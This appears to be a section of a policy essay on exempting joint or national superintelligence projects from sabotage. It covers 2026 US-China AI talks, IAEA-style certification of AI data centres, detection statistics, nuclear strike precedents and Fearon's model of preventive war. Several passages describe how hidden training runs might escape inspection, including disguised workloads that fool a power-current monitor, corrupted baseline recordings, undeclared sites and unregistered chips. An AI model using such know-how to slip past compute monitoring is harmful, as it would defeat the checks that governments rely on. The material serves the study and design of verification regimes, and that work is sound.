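A country outside the council might see a superintelligence owned jointly by the United States and China as worse than one owned by either alone, because the two would no longer restrain each other. Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" for one state's complete dominance over the rest, but two states could also hold one together. The argument from two dangers implies that proof that they had the system under control would not reassure other countries.

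Defenders of joint projects can answer that the owners would check each other, since either could stop the system. This would protect China and the United States well from each other, but it wouldn't protect India when the two agree. Chinese and American citizens might not be safe either, because the two governments could help each other stay in power. Admitting more countries would leave fewer outside, but it would also give more governments a veto and the ability to shut the system down. Allowing two separate joint projects would end the monopoly, but the projects might then race each other.

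The charge is largely correct, but an exemption may still hold without being fair to everyone. It has to satisfy only the few states that could disable the project. Russia is the obvious difficulty, because it has thousands of nuclear warheads and would have good reason to disrupt a joint project that might produce a working missile defence. It also has no part in the US-Chinese talks on AI. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, their joint statement dealt with UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

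Countries without the means to attack still matter as competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A council that ignored outsiders would give them time to build their own projects.

### US-Chinese talks in 2026

Nothing the American and Chinese governments have made public suggests they are discussing joint approval of AI projects. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so its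 use does not mean the talks concern superintelligence. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first US-China exchange on AI in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The two governments prepared the next one through their trade talks. This puts AI on the agenda of an active negotiation, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

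Before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

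The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

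The second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear what, if anything, it produced. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, urged the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such shared requirements would be a modest first step towards authorization, but they would apply only after training, which is too late for a rival that fears the training itself.

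For the incident channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. A joint project would need these arrangements before anyone could sensibly use an off-switch.

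After the Shenzhen summit, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China, but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. If he believes that, he is unlikely to give Beijing a veto over an American training run. At the same summit, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

China has proposed its own institution, a world AI cooperation organization. Premier Li Qiang called for it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China suggested the city as its headquarters. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn. As China presented it then, the organization would help countries coordinate their rules and give poorer ones better access to AI. This might attract governments that resent depending on American chips and models. The proposal did not give the organization power to approve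 or stop frontier projects, and an organization without the United States could not protect a Chinese project from American sabotage.

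## Certifying AI projects through inspection

Whoever authorizes a training run or promises to spare a data centre needs someone to check that the operator follows the terms. Certification is a formal finding by inspectors that a project or facility meets the conditions of an exemption. No organization is known to certify AI projects between rival states. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the US-China dialogue and incident channel have no means of verification. The closest working model is the IAEA's nuclear safeguards system.

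### How nuclear inspectors reach a finding

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) observe that writers on AI tend to conflate two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms control verification lets countries check one another's compliance with agreed limits, using methods that range from very intrusive inspections to sensors that detect nuclear tests from far away. Inspectors certifying an AI project would borrow most of their methods from the IAEA, because they would be looking for diversion from permitted work. But a rival would use the result to decide whether to attack, so it might demand the level of proof it expects in arms control.

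A state that accepts comprehensive safeguards first declares the type and quantity of its nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA then verifies that the declaration is correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to establish, since inspectors must make sure the state has left nothing out.

The basic check is a stocktaking, in which inspectors make their own measurements, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. They calculate

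opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

which should be close to zero. If a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms, receives 200, ships 150 and has 1,046 left, 4 kilograms are missing. That could be a measurement error or, if the material is plutonium, half of a significant quantity.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. If a container's seal is intact and the camera has not recorded anyone opening it, the last measurement is still valid. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Inspection takes a lot of people and equipment. In 2014, the IAEA applied more than 23,000 seals and spent about 13,000 days in the field, on a regular safeguards budget of 131 million euros (IAEA, 2015).

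Until the 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked what states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which, according to an IAEA booklet, aims to provide assurance about undeclared activities as well. States that accept it must declare more and open more places to inspectors. Inspectors made 78 visits under such protocols in 2014.

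Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state, worded according to what inspectors could check. The strongest conclusion is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". If the agency has not finished looking for undeclared material, it reaches this conclusion only about the material the state declared. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, noted in 2026 that 75 states had the stronger conclusion and that the IAEA was still evaluating 63 others with an Additional Protocol. Some states with little nuclear material have agreements that exempt them from filing an initial report or admitting inspectors, and the IAEA warns that this significantly affects its ability to reach a credible conclusion about them.

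These conclusions cover a past year and are based on the evidence inspectors could get. The agency does not guarantee that a state has no secret programme or that it will comply next year.

### The same steps for AI

Inspectors have to account for what AI chips do as well as where they are, because an operator can use a chip for forbidden work without moving it from its rack, whereas uranium cannot become a bomb while it stays in a sealed container. The natural unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the operator has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

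Counting the chips is the easy part of inspecting an AI project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 MIRI survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, judges that inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none are removed, if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. A chip's response times to distant servers could eventually show roughly where it is, but only if engineers can protect its secret key from a government determined to extract it.

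The operator would then declare what the chips had done. Inspectors could collect a hash of each file in the record so that the operator could not alter the record undetected. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The operator would keep the files, and inspectors could later use the hashes to check whether a file was the original.

In the July 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe two ways to produce these records. One relies on confidential computing, a set of security features in some leading AI chips that lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. The other adds new hardware to the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could build and install hardware outside the chips in as little as several months. New features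 inside the chips would take years, and nobody could verify a finished chip's whole structure without destroying it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for the network approach, a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. Optical splitters would let the operator see every bit sent to the inspectors and confirm that they received only hashes. No demonstration device exists yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build one in a few months. A working device would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden run out of the building unrecorded, provided inspectors were sure that no other cable or transmitter led outside, but it would not stop the run itself.

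Inspectors could then pick some of the declared work at random, run it again and compare the results. Since this would expose model weights and customers' data, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the governments would build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computers "a tall order". AI computations also do not always give exactly the same output twice, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

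Measurements from outside the chip could fill some of the gaps. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A monitor learned only the current patterns of the declared work, answering users and sitting idle, and raised an alarm when the current differed. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours without hidden training. Two earlier trials in 2026 taught software to recognise training itself and reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but in one of them detection fell to 43 per cent against a disguise the software had not seen before.

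Kimpson's trial used a single chip and a very small model, and he did not adapt his disguises to the monitor. He also found that if an operator corrupts the recording of honest work, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign that it is failing. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise that recording closely. False alarms would be a problem as well. One every 8.8 hours is very few for one chip, but for 100,000 separately monitored chips it comes to

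100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000

an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands at once and keep them going for weeks. But agents doing AI research are running a finished model, and a monitor that accepts such work as normal would probably not notice them.

Interviews need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues would also use them, but would not let an agreement depend on them, because staff may reveal secrets to the interviewer and may be unreliable. For example, an engineer whose family lives under the inspected government has a strong reason to say that nothing is wrong.

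The chemical weapons treaty already provides a legal model for challenge inspections, but no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so the right may be hard to use even where a treaty grants it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers. Its top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips, and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers think this level is not yet feasible.

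### AI inspectors that report only a verdict

Most of these methods may require inspectors to see the sensitive work they are checking. An AI system could examine it instead. The two governments would agree on the system's code, run it in the neutral data centre and give it the operator's full records. The system would output only "pass", "fail" or "unclear", and the governments would then erase the system.

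Nuclear warhead inspections pose a similar problem, because the inspector must confirm that a warhead is real without learning how to build it. One solution is to compare the warhead with a trusted example. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes an instrument that would do this by counting neutrons at and away from certain energies, without recording the full spectrum. The inspector would learn little more than whether to accept the warhead.

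Inspecting records with an AI model is harder than counting neutrons with a detector, because the model must understand what it reads. General models can already read code and logs, but each government would worry that the other had planted a flaw in the model or written records that would mislead it. Scher and Thiergart say the approach would be very useful but depends on favourable developments in AI.

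Verdicts also leak a little information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a government that could ask whatever it liked might slowly extract a secret. Fixing the questions in advance would prevent most of this. Daley wants tests of how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeatedly and combine the answers with other data. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but this is far from a working system between hostile states.

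An unexplained "fail" would be very weak grounds for an attack. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of automating the checks and having humans judge only ambiguous results. The human inspectors would learn more secrets, but the accused operator would have a chance to explain.

| Task | Exists, or has worked in a trial | Still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Visits, counts and cameras | Chips that securely prove their location |
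| Declaring workloads | Hashes, and confidential computing on some chips | A device that hashes all of a data centre's traffic |
| Checking declarations | Monitoring the current of one chip | Rerunning samples in a neutral data centre |
| Interviews | Long practice in other fields | Protected channels for AI staff |
| Challenge inspections | A legal model in the chemical treaty | A right to enter AI data centres |
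| AI inspectors | Models that can read code and logs | One that both governments trust |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were pessimistic, including rapid progress in algorithms and easy training across many small sites. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research, but point out that access can often substitute for technology. Certifying a project in the next year or two would therefore require many more foreign inspectors inside data centres than certifying one in 2031.

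### How much a clean inspection proves

Inspectors who rerun a random sample of the declared work can calculate how likely they are to catch a violation. If a share f of the units is illicit and they check n of them, the chance of finding at least one illicit unit is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 2 per cent illicit and 80 checks, this is

1 − 0.98^80 ≈ 0.80

If only 0.2 per cent is illicit, reaching the same probability takes about 800 checks. The total amount of work hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula to show that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1 per cent of records.

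Even small shares of a large site's chips matter, since 0.2 per cent of 100,000 chips would pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement after about 145 days.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose what to check at random and always recognise illicit work when they see it. If they miss it half the time, 80 checks have only a 55 per cent chance of finding it, and inspectors need about 160 checks for an 80 per cent chance.

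A rival also has to combine the result with what it believed before. Suppose that it puts the chance of a violation at 15 per cent, and that the inspection catches 80 per cent of violators and never accuses an honest operator. After a pass, the chance of a violation is

(0.15 × 0.2) ÷ (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85) ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4 per cent. In the earlier illustrations, a rival attacked when its estimate was above 10 per cent if the stakes were moderate, and above 1 per cent if they were ten times higher. The pass would protect the project in the first case but not in the second. Another pass would lower the estimate to 0.7 per cent, but only if the new inspection could catch what the old one missed. Repeating a test with the same blind spot adds very little.

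A failed inspection isn't proof either. If the test wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest operators, the chance of a violation after a fail is

(0.15 × 0.8) ÷ (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 0.74

so about one accused operator in four would be innocent. Inspectors should investigate a failed test further before any government acts on it.

### Sites that nobody has declared

Inspectors can draw a random sample only from a list, and a secret data centre is not on it. Suppose the rival's 15 per cent suspicion consists of 10 points for cheating at declared sites and 5 points for a secret site. The same inspection, carried out only at declared sites, leaves a suspicion of

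(0.10 × 0.2 + 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.85) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 per cent, more than twice the earlier figure. Even perfect inspections of the declared sites would leave 5.6 per cent.

AI training leaves no residue like the traces of uranium that nuclear inspectors can find by swabbing surfaces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than the subjects of earlier treaties, because only chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. It suggests secure and anonymous channels for whistleblowers, with strong incentives to use them. It also recommends reading published research, as the IAEA does, though this will mostly reveal work that nobody is trying to hide. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START banned interference with the other side's satellites and other monitoring, and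 an AI agreement could include the same ban.

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for hidden buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory, and a developer that spread its training over many small sites would still need the chips. The weak point is chips sold before tracking began. If a country had 5 million H100-equivalents and 1 per cent were missing from its register, those 50,000 could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about 290 days. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a register would have to include them or leave a gap.

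A rival therefore needs a finding about the whole country as well as one about the project. The IAEA's two standard conclusions, one covering all nuclear material in a country and the other only declared material, would work well for AI inspections.

### Why better monitoring may not help

A complete register of AI data centres, with their chips and power supplies, would also help an adversary choose targets to attack. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who call this trade-off an important obstacle to arms control. One side needs transparency to know that the other is complying, but that transparency may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in an arms race or a war.

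*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warned that advances in monitoring technology can also improve espionage, so better sensors and software will not always solve the problem, even if they let inspectors learn more with less access. In August 2026, Daley argued that AI can make the trade-off worse, because software that finds a hidden training run in chip records may also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. If a government therefore hands over less, more doubt remains about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access.

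His example is the 1963 argument over whether the Soviet Union should accept three inspections a year or seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments picked up 20 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Inspecting three of the tremors at random would find it 15 per cent of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 35 per cent of the time. Seven is better, but neither number gives anything close to certainty, and every visit was also a chance to spy. The governments therefore had to make a political judgment about how much doubt and how much risk of spying they could accept.

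Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to give inspectors evidence of compliance in a form that separates it from other secrets, and to let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this is possible for frontier computing against a hostile state. Harack and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors have less to see.

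The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the whole approach is mistaken because counting and capping suit weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs, such as chips, energy and talent. This is a strong objection to any treaty that tries to limit a country's total AI power, but a weaker one to certifying a single project, which does not restrict the wider competition. The larger obstacle may be politics, which Panda says has held back nuclear verification more than technology has.

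### What a certificate would say

A certificate cannot call a project harmless, because rivals will judge for themselves what threatens them. It can state that inspectors found the agreed conditions met at a named place during a fixed period, and how likely they were to notice a violation. For a site with 100,000 chips, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | One named project at one site, with 100,000 H100-equivalents |
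| Period | 1 to 30 June |
| Finding | No evidence of training above the agreed limit |
| Chip-hours explained | 99.6 per cent of 72 million |
| Largest run that would fit in the gap | About 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Strength of the sampling | An 80 per cent chance of detection if 0.2 per cent of the declared work was illicit |
| Not covered | Undeclared sites, the owner's intentions and anything after 30 June |

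The fifth entry follows from the fourth. Unexplained time of 0.4 per cent is 288,000 chip-hours, and at 40 per cent of peak this allows

288,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

Unexplained chip-hours equivalent to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in one month would be below the training ceiling in MIRI's draft, but a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it the next month. Over twelve months, gaps of that size add up to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the ceiling, so inspectors would have to carry unexplained chip-hours forward from one certificate to the next.

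The certificate should expire while a rival still has time to stop a breakout. In the earlier example, inspectors had 87 days to notice one, so a one-year certificate would have lasted far too long. Thirty days would be reasonable, though the period would have to shrink as training methods improved.

Some events should void the certificate at once, such as refusing a visit, moving chips without notice, tampering with a seal or falsifying a record. A broken camera or an unexplained alarm should only suspend it, perhaps for ten days, while inspectors investigate. Otherwise an honest operator could lose its protection because of a power cut. If a rival's spies report a violation that the inspectors missed, the rival should have to request a challenge inspection before it treats the certificate as void. The rival would probably resist that rule if it thought a visit would reveal its sources.

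A longer interruption is much harder to repair. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that the IAEA had been unable to enter Iran's bombed nuclear facilities since the war of June 2025, although inspectors had returned to almost all the undamaged ones. The agency is supposed to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but it could no longer say how much Iran had at the affected sites or where it was. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic near the entrance to a storage tunnel, but not what the traffic was for.

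If inspectors returned to those sites, they could at least look for the uranium and weigh it. At an AI site, they could count the chips again and find every one in its place without learning what the chips had done in the meantime. In a 12-day gap, 100,000 chips could perform

100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 1.04 × 10^6 ≈ 4 × 10^25 FLOP

or about twice what GPT-4's training took. Unless tamper-proof records survived, inspectors would have to count all of that time as unexplained.

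## Whether rivals would honour an exemption

A certificate protects an AI project only if a rival that reads it holds back. No government has yet faced that choice over AI, but several have had to decide whether to attack nuclear sites that were open to inspectors, and some did attack.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built research reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Sigvard Eklund, the agency's head, told the UN Security Council (*2288th Meeting*, 1981) that inspectors had checked the reactor's first 12 kilograms of uranium fuel in January and found none missing. He said Israel had "evidently not felt assured by our findings".

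Israel was worried about the plutonium that the Osiraq reactor might make later. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much it could have produced. The Israelis estimated 8 kilograms a year, the French 4, the Iraqis 2 and the CIA 1. By these estimates, the reactor would have taken between one and eight years to produce the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

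Reiter thinks inspections would probably have caught any diversion. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times, and French technicians on site could have reported this and had the fuel supply cut off. But counting fuel could not remove Israel's grounds for suspicion. Saddam Hussein had said in 1975 that buying the reactor was the first step towards an "Arab atomic weapon", and by Reiter's account he ordered his scientists in 1979 to build one.

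Israel had already tried to stop the reactor before the air strike. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the reactor cores before they could be shipped. An exemption that ruled out bombing but not covert sabotage would not have protected Iraq from that earlier attack, and an AI exemption with the same terms would have the same gap.

In *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's air strike on Iraq's nuclear reactor, called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution while assuring Israel that their alliance was as strong as ever. That September the IAEA's member states suspended the agency's assistance to Israel, according to the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27*. Farley concludes in *Israel's Deadly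 Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* that the condemnation had little lasting effect and that the strike even became respectable.

Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor had a less reassuring effect on Iraq. Reiter finds that Saddam put more resources into the nuclear programme and moved it out of sight. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but a decade later the country was close to being able to make a bomb. The two accounts disagree about how serious Iraq was before 1981, but in both, Israel destroyed a site open to inspectors and later faced a threat from hidden ones.

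### Iraq, 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes 237 inspections, most of them unannounced, at about 148 locations. Iraq opened every site the agency asked to see, and the agency found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, though it had not had time to finish its assessment.

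A separate UN team under Hans Blix was looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It found one clear breach, a missile that could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying the missiles. On 7 March 2003, Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, according to the United Nations (2003). France's foreign minister warned against letting military plans set the timetable for inspections. The American and British governments answered that Iraq had acted only because an army was waiting on its border.

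The UN withdrew its inspectors from Iraq on 18 March 2003, and the war began the next day, as Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*. UN News' *Probe for Iraqi weapons should have continued* reports that he had objected to ending inspections after three and a half months. American teams later searched the country and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

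Clean inspections do little to persuade a government that expects cheats to pass them. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that its rival is cheating, and thinks inspectors would miss nine cheats in ten. After a pass, its estimate is

(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89

which is almost where it started. An AI developer under similar suspicion could open every data centre it owned and gain very little.

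### The Iran deal and the strikes of 2025

The 2015 deal with Iran was close to an exemption. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and in return other governments lifted sanctions and tolerated its enrichment. The IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits when Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. He objected mainly to the deal's terms, which let some limits expire and did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. Iran lost most of the benefit of the deal even though it had met the conditions.

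Iran was no longer complying by June 2025. It had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, and on 12 June the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and nobody from the agency has ever seen the plant. Iranian and American negotiators had planned to meet on 15 June.

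The IAEA pulled all its inspectors out of Iran by the end of June for their safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that Iranian nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026. In November the United States, which had bombed some of the sites, joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" over access to them, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the agency's failure to verify the uranium is not evidence that Iran has diverted it, but a suspicious government may treat it as evidence anyway. An attack on an inspected site can therefore create grounds for another attack.

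### Japan, Brazil and Argentina

Japan enriches uranium and has spent decades developing the means to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. At the end of 2023 it owned about 44.5 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which some 8.6 tonnes were in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The domestic stock alone amounts to

8,600 ÷ 8 = 1,075

significant quantities, yet no government threatens to bomb it.

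In 1977 the Carter administration tried to stop Japan from opening a reprocessing plant at Tokai, but the two allies negotiated, and an agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. Japan also has less need for a bomb while the United States protects it. China has no such ties to Japan and regularly criticises its plutonium stockpile. China probably leaves Japan alone more because an attack could mean war with the United States than because it trusts the inspectors.

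Brazil and Argentina had no shared protector. Both developed uranium enrichment in secret, partly under military governments, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the late 1980s their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. The IAEA inspects alongside them. The arrangement survived a dispute in 2004, when Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors to protect its technology, and Brazil and the IAEA had to negotiate what the inspectors could see.

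Mutual inspection built on some existing trust between the two governments. They had settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979, and both countries had returned to civilian rule by 1985.

### Why some sites were left alone

| Case | Relations | Access | Remaining suspicion | Cost of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel and Iraq were enemies | IAEA and French technicians, but no Israelis | Strong | Low |
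| Iraq, 2003 | Hostile since the 1991 war | UN inspectors, for under four months | Very strong | Washington expected a quick victory |
| Iran, 2025 | Hostile | IAEA, with growing gaps | Strong | Lower after Israel had damaged Iran's air defences |
| Japan | American ally, Chinese rival | IAEA | Weak in Washington, stronger in Beijing | Very high |
| Brazil and Argentina | Former rivals | Each other's inspectors and the IAEA | Moderate at first | High compared with the gain |

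The attackers in the first three cases also believed they had a great deal at stake. Israel thought an Iraqi bomb could threaten its existence, whereas by 1991 neither Brazil nor Argentina expected the other to invade. Five cases are too few to separate these influences, because lower suspicion, lower stakes and better access tend to occur together between friendly states. But third-party access was clearly not enough to protect a site from an enemy that suspected a grave threat.

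China and the United States are not allies, they do not inspect each other's data centres, and MAIM's proponents think the stakes could hardly be higher. The two countries resemble the peaceful cases mainly in that an attacker would have much to lose. This should protect data centres from missiles much better than from covert sabotage, where the attacker has less to lose and can deny involvement.

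### A promise that a growing power cannot make

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how two states can fight even when each knows the other's strength and aims. If one is becoming stronger, it will be able to demand more later. It may promise restraint, but nobody can enforce the promise once that state is strong enough to break it. Its rival may therefore attack while it still can, for fear of "the peace it will have to accept" later.

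In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 each year. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 this year and p2 in every later year, and the winner takes everything from then on. Both value next year's share at δ times this year's, where δ is below 1, and a war costs the declining state c. It will attack if

δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)²

Suppose the rising state is home to an AI developer whose systems will raise its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent within a year. Let δ be 0.9 and c be 1. Everything in dispute, now and in the future, is then worth 10. By attacking now, the rival can expect

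0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year a war would bring it only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the stronger state need never offer it more than that. In today's terms, waiting is worth

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

so the rival attacks, although the developer has broken no rule. If the new systems raised the chance of winning to only 55 per cent, waiting would be worth 4.15 and the rival would hold back.

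The speed of the change matters as well as its size. In the same example, a rise from 50 to 80 per cent could happen peacefully over four years, but only if the rising state conceded almost everything in dispute during that time.

A developer can stay within an exemption based on a fixed number of chips and still build more powerful AI every year, because training methods improve. Inspectors can certify that the developer has met every condition so far. That makes a rival think the project is less likely to be secretly destabilizing, but the rival still doesn't know what the developer's government will demand when its AI is far ahead.

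*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It estimates that a state that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, after which no outside power could hold it to its treaties. The essay argues that rivals need not object to the technology itself and would welcome a guaranteed share of its benefits, but would have no reason to believe the guarantee.

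The state that grants the exemption also has trouble committing to it. If it asks a developer to give up half its chips in return for safety, the developer's country will be weaker when the next demand comes. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there. Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism underlies preventive wars and disputes of this kind. The US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 would give a government particular reason to worry that an exemption would not last.

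None of this makes an attack inevitable. Fearon thinks Germany's fear of growing Russian power in 1914 made war more likely in combination with other causes, but probably did not cause it alone. In his model, the winner of a war also keeps everything for good, whereas sabotage that only delays an AI project by a year is worth much less to the attacker.

### Making the promise more believable

Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory once let their rivals take some as well. An AI developer's government could match each expansion of an exempt site by giving its rival chips or model access. In the example above, this would work if it kept the chance of winning near 55 per cent. But it would also spread powerful AI more widely, which American export controls aim to prevent.

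Review dates would let governments adjust the limits as training methods improve, but it is harder to decide what should happen if a review fails. A rival may attack shortly before the deadline if the limits are due to lapse, while a developer about to lose its protection has reason to hurry and hide its work. The safer default would be to keep both the limits and the protection in force and lower the permitted number of chips by a formula agreed at the start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any deterrence regime to be temporary, so even a good formula may only help for a while.

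A graduated response would commit the rival to ask questions first, then inspect, then demand a pause, and use sabotage only if all of that failed. Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. This approach helped with Iraq's missiles, where inspectors found a breach and Iraq started to correct it, but it was limited because Washington's suspicions went far beyond missiles. The rival would also have to complete the steps within the site's breakout time.

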